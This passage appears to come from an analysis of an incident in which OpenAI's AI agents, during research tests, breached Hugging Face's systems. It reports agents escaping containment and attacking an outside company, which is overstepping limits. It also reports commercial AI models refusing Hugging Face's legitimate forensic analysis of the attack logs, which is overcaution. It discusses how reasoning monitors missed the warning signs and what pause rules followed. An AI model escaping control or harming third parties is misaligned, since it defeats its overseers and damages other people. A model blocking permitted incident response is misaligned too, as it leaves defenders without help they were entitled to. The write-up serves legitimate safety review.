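OpenAI was already using other models to look for warning signs in the reasoning its models write as they work. But this monitoring focused more on the coding agents used by its own staff than on research tests like these. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

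That claim is plausible, but it's the company's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for. METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards. An alert more than a day ahead would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June OpenAI had two weeks' warning, and staff had already connected the activity with the right test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly reported that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

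The clearest missing safeguard was therefore a rule for what to do when nobody was sure how serious an alert was. OpenAI has since adopted one. Its monitoring is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

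If OpenAI had followed such a rule on 27 June and classed the alert as severe, it could have paused the test within about an hour instead of letting it run for another eight days. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but a research test can usually be restarted, and pausing one does much less harm than crashing a customer's computers. It therefore makes sense to accept more false positives for a faster response. The rule alone would not have prevented the mistake of 7 July, when OpenAI resumed the tests after a repair that was too narrow. Before resuming them, the company would also have had to check whether agents could find another way out.

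After Hugging Face discovered the attack, its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial AI models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and says it completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

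Other companies' defences wrongly blocked Hugging Face's requests while it was trying to limit the damage from a real attack. The company didn't report how much time it lost as a result. It advises organisations to choose and test a self-hosted model before an incident, which would remove at least this source of delay.
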